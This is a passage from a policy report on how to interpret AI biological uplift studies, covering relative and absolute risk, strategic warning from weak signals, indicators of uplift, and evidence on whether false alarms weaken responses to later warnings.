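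None of this shows which response is right. A relative figure can exaggerate an individual's risk, but an absolute figure can make a risk shared by millions look trivial. Cochrane also found no studies that involved policymakers or measured what people did afterwards.

### What the 4.16-fold figure hides

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices with AI, but they give the underlying rates only later in the paper: about 5% correct without AI and just over 17% with it. Someone who reads only the abstract may not realise that novices with AI still got more than four in five problems wrong.

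The ratio of those two rates is also only about 3.4. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues label its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) that way. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. When AI raises the success rate, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates if success is rare, but larger if success is common. This makes it hard to interpret the UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI gave novices 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. If 10% could do it without AI, 34% could with it, or 3.4 times as many. If half could do it without AI, 82% could with it, or only 1.6 times as many.

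An average also hides differences between tasks. The table shows average scores on four of them:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Questions about working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

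The virology questions have the highest ratio, but AI added far more points on the coding task. On the design task, the two groups did about equally well, with no significant advantage from AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because all participants had received the key research paper. If so, the ratio depends heavily on what materials the comparison group has.

The absolute figure can mislead as well. Experts scored only 22% on the virology questions, where participants had to identify every correct statement to get credit, so a score of 17% is less of a failure than it sounds. The 17% is also a share of answers, and all the written answers came from ten people, so it does not mean that 17% of novices became competent.

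Developers can report uplift in the same way in a system card, as the average score of plans written with AI divided by the average score of plans written without it. The AI group can score at most five times as high as the internet-only group if the internet-only group scores 20%, but at most twice as high if it scores 50%. A developer could therefore report a lower ratio for a better model just because the comparison group was stronger, which can easily happen by chance with eight to ten people in a group. A score of 60% also does not mean that a plan has a 60% chance of working, because the missing marks may include an essential step.

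### Seven steps and many attempts

Ratios are particularly easy to misread when success takes several steps. Olvera's chain has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 90% at two of the steps, the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.8% to 2.5% (0.5⁵ × 0.9²). AI would more than triple the attacker's chance, but 97.5% of attempts would still fail.

The exact ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)², or 3.24, and it stays the same however hard the other five steps are. The absolute gain does not:

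| Chance at each of the other five steps | Whole chain without AI | Whole chain with AI | Extra successes per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.8% | 47.8% | 331,000 |
| 50% | 0.78% | 2.53% | 17,500 |
| 10% | 0.00025% | 0.00081% | 6 |

"AI triples an attacker's chance of success" would be accurate in all three cases.

Whether a small absolute gain matters also depends on how many people try. The next table uses the middle row and assumes that each person makes one attempt, independently of the others:

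| People attempting | At least one succeeds, without AI | At least one succeeds, with AI | Expected successes, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.008 → 0.025 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 22.6% | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| 100 | 54% | 92% | 0.8 → 2.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 → 25 |

If one person tries, AI raises the chance of a success by less than two percentage points. If 100 people try, it raises the chance of at least one success by 38 points. If 1,000 try, someone almost certainly succeeds with or without AI, so that chance barely changes, but AI still triples the expected number of successes.

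These numbers are not estimates of real attacks. So few people have tried to carry out a biological attack that the first two rows are probably closer to reality than the last two. But AI could also make an attack look easier and persuade more people to try, and a ratio of success rates would not include that effect. And if one success could kill thousands of people, even an increase of two percentage points might justify expensive precautions.

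### When only a ratio is available

Relative figures are useful when nobody knows the baseline, as with biological attacks. Two of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters whose estimates of outbreak risk differ 200-fold could still agree that AI triples the risk. If AI affects only some of the steps in an attack, researchers can also estimate the ratio from those steps alone, without knowing how hard the others are.

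The committee behind the pill warning was in a similar position. *The statistical basis of public policy* describes the committee's evidence as four case-control studies. In these studies, researchers start with people who have had a clot and others who have not, then compare the share of each group that took the newer pill. Because the researchers choose how many people with clots to include, their data can give a ratio but cannot show how common clots are.

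Baseline estimates can also change more than ratios do. *Don't panic about the pill, it's safer than driving to work*, in The Conversation, gives worst-case figures of five to eight clots per 10,000 women a year on older pills and nine to 14 on newer ones. The ratio is still a little under two, but the absolute increase is roughly three to four times the 1 in 7,000 that Gigerenzer cites. (Del Bono and colleagues consider even the doubling disproved.) In medicine generally, relative effects tend to be more consistent than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. Doctors can therefore often apply a ratio from a trial to patients with a different baseline risk.

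That argument is weaker for AI uplift because an adviser has no single ratio to apply to every baseline. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 5.4 across four of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, and was 0.79 for the core tasks in the Active Site trial.

Officials also cannot decide what to do from a ratio alone. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* calls relative risks "opaque" because they don't show how likely a harm is. Officials may not need to respond if a risk triples from one in a billion, but a tripling from one in a hundred could justify a very expensive response.

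But officials don't always need an exact baseline, because experts who disagree widely about it may still agree that it is high enough to act on. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and stops AI from tripling the annual chance of an outbreak that would do $1 trillion in damage. Tripling would add twice the baseline risk, so the safeguard pays for itself if the baseline is above 0.005% a year. About three-quarters of the institute's forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak at that level or higher. Their question included accidents, which AI help for attackers would not triple, so the example is only an illustration.

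### From test scores to attacks

That calculation requires a ratio of attack probabilities, and a ratio of test scores is a poor substitute. Getting 3.4 times as many answers right would make an attack 3.4 times as likely to succeed only if one step depended entirely on such an answer and the attacker had no other way to find it. The increase would be smaller if the attacker could ask an expert. If the attacker got the same help at two separate steps, the ratios would multiply, making success nearly 12 times as likely.

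Novices also have to know which answers to trust. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A mistake that loses one mark on a test can waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

Even a ratio measured in a laboratory would probably overstate the change in risk. Forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the lab to only about double the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

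### A format with both figures

A report on uplift should state what the researchers measured and what they counted, then give both rates, the difference and the ratio. For the two main studies, that would look like this:

| | Computer-based study (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measured | Correct answers to hard biology problems | Completing all three core tasks |
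| Denominator | Answers | People |
| Internet only | About 5 in 100 | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| With AI | About 17 in 100 | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Difference | About 12 points higher | 1.4 points lower |
| Ratio | About 3.4 | 0.79 |
| Uncertainty | Odds ratio from 2.63 to 6.87 | Ratio from 0.24 to 2.62 |

The first two rows prevent the most serious mistake, reading the two ratios as conflicting measurements of the same thing. Medical researchers often get these details wrong. *Exploring the characteristics, methods and reporting of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* found correct absolute effects in only 22 of 100 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the outcome named beside the absolute figure did not match the one described elsewhere.

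The order of the rows can also influence readers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites research in which people perceived less risk when they saw the baseline before the increase. That order suits a warning like the one about the pill, where the danger was small but the ratio was frightening. With AI uplift it might reassure officials too much, so an adviser should give the ratio straight after the difference. No format will help much if readers are so frightened that they ignore the odds, which psychologists call probability neglect.

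If a minister asks for the same table for attacks, the adviser should admit that nobody can fill it in rather than offer the 3.4 or the 0.79.

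## When do weak signals justify a warning?

Ministers must decide how to respond to rising AI test scores, an inconclusive trial and disagreement among experts, even though nobody can give them a reliable probability of an AI-assisted biological attack. Intelligence analysts call this problem strategic warning, the task of alerting decision-makers to an emerging threat early enough for them to change policy. Such warnings usually have to rest on weak signals, meaning early, ambiguous evidence that is hard to tell from noise, because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it.

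### Why warnings fail

American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes in 1941, but the attack on Pearl Harbor still came as a surprise. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Wohlstetter (1962) explained this by distinguishing signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of incomplete and conflicting evidence around it. Other reports suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The signals were easy to pick out only after the attack. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", the habit of watching a few familiar dangers.

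The Arab oil embargo of 1973 took many companies by surprise. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), Ansoff argued that managers should match their response to the quality of their information. A vague threat justifies paying closer attention and keeping options open, but more expensive action can wait until the threat is clearer. The idea has been popular, but *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a literature review, calls for a clearer definition and finds little research on how to analyse such signals.

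Scholars disagree about who is usually at fault when a warning fails. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, drew on three decades as a US warning analyst and mainly blamed analysts, who often had the relevant facts but had not examined them thoroughly. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, blamed leaders more, because they often dismiss correct estimates. He doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would help much.

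In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) question how many real warnings leaders received. They studied three states and three international organisations before and during the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. Most of the analysis that officials received was either not clearly presented as a warning or hedged so heavily that readers could miss the point. Meyer and colleagues' book, *Warning about War*, therefore challenges accounts that mainly blame leaders for not listening.

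Grabo, an intelligence analyst, saw colleagues hedge their warnings because they feared being wrong. They expected more blame for predicting something that did not happen than for failing to predict something that did. An adviser on AI uplift has the same incentive to bury a warning in caveats.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the mistakes that any warning system can make. Suppose a threat is real in 1% of the situations that analysts examine. When it is real, a certain signal appears 80% of the time, which is the hit rate. When there is no threat, the signal still appears 10% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. In 1,000 situations, analysts would see:

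| | Threat is real | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 8 hits | 99 false alarms | 107 |
| No signal | 2 misses | 891 correct silences | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 signals come from real threats, so a signal raises the probability of a threat from 1% to about 7.5%. Many people would guess near 80%, because they forget how rare the threat is. The false alarm *ratio*, the share of signals with no threat behind them, is about 93%, even though the false alarm *rate* is only 10%.

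Analysts can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more threats. If a stricter standard cut the false alarm rate to 1% and the hit rate to 50%, about one warning in three would be correct, but analysts would miss five of the ten threats instead of two.

More signals help, provided they are independent. The signal in the example is eight times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not (80% against 10%), so each independent signal multiplies the odds of a real threat by eight. The probability rises from 1% before any signal to 7.5% after one, 39% after two and 84% after three. But if all three signals came from the same source, the probability would still be close to 7.5%.

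Grabo describes a study that applied this method, known as Bayesian updating, to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In mid-September the odds were more than three to one against the Soviet Union placing strategic missiles in Cuba. The odds had become even by about 7 October, roughly a week before American intelligence found the missiles. But the researchers calculated these odds after the crisis, and Grabo cautions that such exercises cannot recreate the confusion of a live one.

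Real warnings are also harder to sort into four categories. An analyst can correctly predict an attack but get its date wrong, which Grabo considers a common error. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the practice of sorting warnings only into successes and failures.

### When is acting worth the cost?

Whether a 7.5% chance justifies action depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting avoids an expected loss of *p* × *L*, but costs *C* whether or not the threat is real. An official who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore act when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

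*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates the rule with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. If a wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $200 each, answering saves $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to nine in ten of his calls could be false.

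The same signal can justify one measure and not another. The table uses invented figures for a threat that would do $10 billion in damage:

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided if the threat is real | Act above | Expected saving at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for better evidence | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Prepare safeguards for later use | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% | $150 million |
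| Restrict the technology now | $2 billion | $8 billion | 25% | $600 million |

Paying for better evidence is worthwhile even at the starting probability of 1%. One signal justifies preparing safeguards, but restricting the technology would take two independent signals. (The table compares each measure with doing nothing. If officials had already taken the cheaper ones, the restrictions would have less damage left to prevent.)

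Officials seem to apply a rough version of this rule. Grabo thought they were most receptive to weak early warnings when they could respond with a low-risk step, such as a diplomatic approach, and least receptive when they would have to move troops or reverse a recent policy. An adviser who wants a weak signal taken seriously should therefore propose a low-risk step along with it.

The rule also separates the adviser's job from the minister's. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a warning without a probability has made an assumption about the audience's costs and losses. It is usually better for the adviser to estimate the probability and for the minister to judge what a restriction would cost.

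The calculation assumes that an official must act now or never, but officials can often wait for another signal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice for an analyst who must either warn now or wait for more information. Waiting makes sense for an expensive measure if better evidence will arrive in time to use it. If a safeguard takes a year to introduce, evidence that arrives six months before the harm is too late. The calculation also assumes that a false alarm won't make people less willing to respond to the next warning.

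### When nobody knows the probability

The rule works well for weather because forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past forecasts. Nobody can do that for biological attacks. The middle half of estimates for a major outbreak from the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters ranges from 0.005% to 1%. If they all saw the signal from the example, that range would shift to about 0.04% to 7.5%. None of the three measures in the table would be worth its cost at the lower end of the new range, but two would be at the upper end.

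Analysts would also have to guess the signal's accuracy, because without a record of past attacks they can't estimate how often a sign precedes one. Grabo noticed that people who start with different odds tend to end with different ones, and that an analyst who dislikes the result can adjust the inputs until it feels right.

Another difficulty is that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous guessed loss can't settle which policy is right. If an official assumes that an attack could kill a billion people, almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. But the same reasoning could justify the opposite policy, since restrictions on AI might delay a vaccine that would stop a natural pandemic.

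The threshold for a measure is still useful when experts disagree about the risk, because they may agree on whether the risk is above it. Officials can also favour measures that would be useful under several risk models and easy to reverse. These measures are often cheap, but low cost doesn't justify a measure that has no effect.

### Two biological weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. US intelligence suspected an accident at a military site, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible,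 since people can catch anthrax that way.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but badly underestimated its size until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The outbreak was a typical weak signal because it was more likely if the Soviet Union had a secret programme but could have happened without one. It justified further investigation but wasn't proof. Grabo warns about colleagues who find an innocent explanation for each sign and never consider the signs together. The Soviet case also shows the value of a source with direct access, because analysts cannot tell from a satellite photograph whether a laboratory is making vaccines or weapons.

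On Iraq, analysts made the opposite mistake by treating weak evidence as strong. Iraq had made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and did not admit it until 1995, so suspicion was reasonable. In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Their claim that it had mobile production laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him, but American analysts had no direct access. Some officials in both countries doubted his story, but the estimate did not include their doubts.

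When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he cited three further sources, one of whom US intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. After the invasion, investigators found no biological weapons, and Curveball later admitted that he had lied. In the arithmetic above, three independent signals raise a 1% probability to 84%, but a fabricated report should not raise it at all.

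Analysts also gave too little weight to UN inspectors' failure to find weapons after returning to Iraq in late 2002, partly because they expected Iraq to hide them. If the inspections were as accurate as the signal in the example, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had the weapons should have lowered that estimate to about 18% after a search found nothing. If people treat a failed search as a sign of guilt too, no search result can lower their estimate.

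Earlier failures may have made the agencies more willing to believe the worst. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and had failed to prevent the September 11 attacks. Grabo saw a similar reaction in 1968. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised many American analysts, some of them became alarmed about Romania, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering there.

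Grabo argues that in crises the most accurate judgements have often come from a minority of analysts within each agency, and that officials should ask to hear dissenting views. But dissenters sometimes argue against alarm, as those who correctly doubted Curveball did. People are also more likely to remember a lone analyst who predicted a war than the many who predicted wars that never happened. A minister should therefore hear the dissenters' evidence as well as their conclusion.

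Advisers assessing AI uplift need to check whether alarming reports share a source. Five news stories about models outscoring virologists might all rest on SecureBio's test, in which case they count as one signal. Outside experts should also check developers' judgements about their own models, since developers choose the tests and sell the product.

### Which observations would be indicators of uplift?

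Grabo distinguishes an indicator, a step that analysts expect to see before an attack and put on a list in advance, from an indication, which is evidence that the step is really happening. A list for AI uplift might include the following. The lead times are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Indicator | How strongly it points to greater danger | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Models outscore experts on written biology tests | Weakly, because scores can rise without helping novices | Possibly years |
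| New models avoid the mistakes that held back novices in the Active Site trial | Moderately, because better advice may still be hard to carry out | Months or more |
| Novices with AI do significantly better in a wet-lab trial | Strongly for uplift, but less so for attacks | Months at most, since people already have the models |
| An open-weight model matches one that needed strict safeguards | Strongly, if the safeguards were what limited misuse | Little, because nobody can recall the model |
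| Investigators find that AI helped a real plot | Very strongly | Little or none |

Strong indicators arrive late, so an early warning has to rely on weak ones. A sign is evidence of a threat only if it is more likely when the threat is real than when it isn't, and AI models' scores on biology tests would probably rise in either case. Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing today's scores if AI greatly helped novices, and an 80% chance if it did not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that AI greatly helped novices should then raise that estimate to only about 54%.

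A significant result from a wet-lab trial would be much stronger evidence, but trials can take months to be published, as Active Site's did. If that trial had found a large effect, open models might have caught up with the ones it tested by the time officials read about it. Faster publication would therefore give officials useful extra time to respond, even if trials were no more frequent.

Readers should not treat the lead times as a countdown. Analysts once divided indicators of war into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but Grabo reports that they largely abandoned this division because it could mislead. Some Soviet units moved to the Czechoslovak border in May 1968 and waited more than three months before invading. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union completed its preparations in a few days. AI indicators could also appear out of order, such as if an experienced scientist misused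 a model before any trial showed that it helped novices.

An empty row in the table is not always reassuring either. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, but argues that this should not end the inquiry. That is reasonable, because a sign that appears only at the last moment will be absent for most of the time a danger is growing. Grabo adds that even in a major crisis, analysts can expect to see only a small fraction of the indicators on their list, and that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself. Someone still has to judge what the observed indicators mean together.

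### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance so quickly that they are unprepared.

Critics want firmer evidence before governments regulate. Officials who act on a threat that turns out not to exist can do great harm, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed, and rules are often hard to repeal. Restrictions on AI models also burden researchers who use the models to develop medicines, and that burden is more certain than the benefits. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

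Supporters of earlier action reply that developers hold much of the data, so some evidence will never appear unless governments ask for it. Waiting for certainty can also mean acting only after the harm has occurred. In intelligence, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* associates high confidence with unambiguous warnings and moderate or low confidence with ambiguous ones. An official who acts only on high confidence will therefore ignore most early warnings.

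The action rule narrows this dispute, because critics have a strong case against costly restrictions based on test scores alone but a much weaker one against paying for trials or requiring developers to report incidents. In 2025 Newsom signed a different law, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Measures like these cost less than broad restrictions and produce some of the evidence critics want.

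The Cuban missile crisis is a useful precedent for seeking evidence first. Grabo argues that even if analysts had correctly predicted the missiles in September 1962, President Kennedy could not have confronted the Soviet Union without proof. He needed intelligence agencies to find evidence that would confirm or dismiss the suspicion, and photographs from a spy plane provided it in October.

Gathering more evidence can become an excuse for delay. Officials can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which results would trigger stronger measures. They should also be more willing to act on weak evidence when waiting could allow a step that cannot be undone. Nobody can take back an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, whereas a government can repeal an unnecessary reporting rule and a developer can still release a model after a few months' delay.

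## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Acting on weak signals can be worthwhile even if most prove false, provided that officials take the next warning just as seriously. If they take it less seriously, the false alarm has done harm beyond the money spent responding to it.

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, caused by earlier false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the shock and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less.

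Breznitz mainly measured fear, but people can take shelter without being very frightened. According to *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), his work also suggested that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. Researchers had to study people's behaviour to find out whether they then ignore the next warning.

### A game about icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students. For some it recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing, and for others it waited for 20%, 30% or 40%:

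| Computer recommends salt at | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of freezing | 56 | 38 | 68% |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% |

Students with the 68% false-alarm ratio followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions than those with the 64% ratio. The researchers said this was the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015), though they called the effect moderate. Cutting the ratio from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. At 53%, students again followed the advice less, perhaps because the computer now gave no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

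The difference between 68% and 64% is small, but it came from only 11 extra recommendations, nine of them false. The extra recommendations were also bad advice, since salting at a 10% chance of freezing means paying $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500. The students may therefore have been right to ignore some of the advice, but their decisions got worse overall, so they probably ignored good advice too.

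Telling students the probability of freezing along with the advice improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. In an earlier version of the game, students who saw inaccurate forecasts first later trusted accurate ones less than students who started with accurate ones. Lost trust may be slow to return, at least over a few dozen rounds.

### Tornado warnings

Most people don't get 60 warnings in an hour, so evidence from real hazards matters more. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies between areas, so researchers can compare areas with higher and lower shares.

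Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimate that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, with other factors held constant. However, casualty records do not show who heard a warning or what they did about it.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people by telephone in counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning in the previous few weeks. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. In their model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

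Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part. The interviews covered only 17 events, each in a different county, and those counties may have differed in ways other than their false alarm ratios.

By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

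### Actual and perceived false alarms

People who receive tornado warnings know much less about false alarms than the villagers in Aesop's fable, who run up the hill and find no wolf. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often this happened, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings had been false in most of the counties studied. Neither this study nor one by Lim and colleagues found a reliable link between a county's actual share of false warnings and what residents believed it to be.

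People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning with no good basis. Another 7% thought of a test or a faulty siren. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) argues that the official statistics don't count false alarms accurately. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area, even if one destroys houses just outside it.

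The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things:

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Ratio set by the researchers | Choices in a game | Less compliance at the highest ratio |
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio for the area | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Action in a recent storm | Less action where the ratio was higher |
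| Trainor and colleagues | Ratio that residents perceived | Action in a recent storm | No significant link |
| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Survey answers about protective action | No significant link |
| Lim and colleagues | Ratio that residents perceived | Survey answers about protective action | More action where people perceived more false alarms |

In both surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from studies that used actual false-alarm ratios, and even those disagree. If actual false alarms do discourage people, they must do so without people keeping an accurate count, perhaps because someone who has taken shelter several times unnecessarily is slower to do it again. Unmeasured differences between counties could produce the same pattern.

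Frequent false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but far less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Many Americans still take shelter when warned, even though three out of four warnings are false alarms.

### Hurricanes and near misses

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered two almost identical evacuations of the coast, for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran. Both storms hit North Carolina instead. Within two weeks of the second, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 residents of two coastal towns. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. Of those who said they would stay for the next hurricane, most thought their homes were safe, and only a few gave the earlier false alarms as a reason.

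Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a cry-wolf effect by prompting more people to evacuate. Dow also saw officials lose credibility. Among people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. They preferred to judge the storm for themselves, often using the Weather Channel. A false alarm may therefore reduce officials' influence even if people continue to protect themselves.

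Bertha might also count as a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by good luck did not. (Mackie uses the term for a dangerous event that nobody had warned about.) People who had experienced a near miss took fewer precautions against the next threat. Newswise reports that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the public.

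The same researchers later found that people's responses to a near miss depend on how they interpret it (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*). People who see it as a disaster that did not happen feel safer and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more willing to take precautions.

Officials can therefore influence what people learn from an unfulfilled warning. Suppose police arrest someone who used an AI model to plan a biological attack. If officials report only that the plot failed, people may conclude that the existing defences work. The report should include the fact that a neighbour happened to call the police, if that is the only reason the plot failed.

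### Two influenza alarms

Pandemics are a closer parallel to biological attacks than tornadoes, because few people live through more than two or three pandemics. In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread far beyond the base. Officials halted the programme in December after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

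The many writers who blame this episode for lasting distrust of vaccines rarely cite measurements of trust from before and after it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote the best-known account for the US health secretary in 1978, too early to measure any lasting effect. Even a clear fall in trust would be hard to interpret, because people had reason to be angry both that the pandemic hadn't arrived and that the vaccine had hurt some of those who took it.

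In 2009, the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic. The virus did spread around the world, so this was not strictly a false alarm. Later estimates put first-year deaths at about 150,000 to 575,000. But the pandemic was milder than many had feared, and governments had bought large amounts of vaccine that nobody used. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of exaggerating the danger.

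France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. In a regular national health survey, the share of French adults in favour of vaccination fell from 90% in 2005 to 61% in 2010, then recovered to 79% by 2014. Among people advised to have a seasonal flu vaccine, uptake fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% the following winter.

These falls may have had causes other than a false alarm. Interviews for the 2010 survey began in October 2009, when the vaccination campaign was only starting, so some people turned against vaccines before anyone could tell how severe the pandemic would be. In the United States, seasonal vaccine uptake rose from about 41% to 43% over the same two winters, although the government had also begun recommending the vaccine to nearly everyone.

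During COVID-19, Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested how people react when they learn that experts were wrong. They showed Germans ten real statements by scientists about the virus. Some participants saw eight that had turned out correct and two that had turned out wrong, while others saw the reverse. Across three experiments with 3,761 people, those who saw mostly wrong statements trusted scientists less, by about 0.6 standard deviations, but were just as willing to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks and get vaccinated.

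Like Dow's interviews, this suggests that people can lose trust in experts and still plan to protect themselves. But Wingen and colleagues measured only intentions, and they left out any statement about whether protective measures worked. A scientist who had been wrong about masks might have had more trouble persuading people to wear them.

### GPT-2 and the safeguards of 2025

People who think AI companies exaggerate danger often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it was concerned that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or impersonate others. Journalists wrote about an AI "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse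 so far.

By then the warning looked like a false alarm to many people, but OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible. Its concern may also have been early rather than baseless, since in 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns had used its newer models to write posts and articles. GPT-2 still gave sceptics a memorable story, but nobody appears to have measured whether that story made officials less receptive to later warnings.

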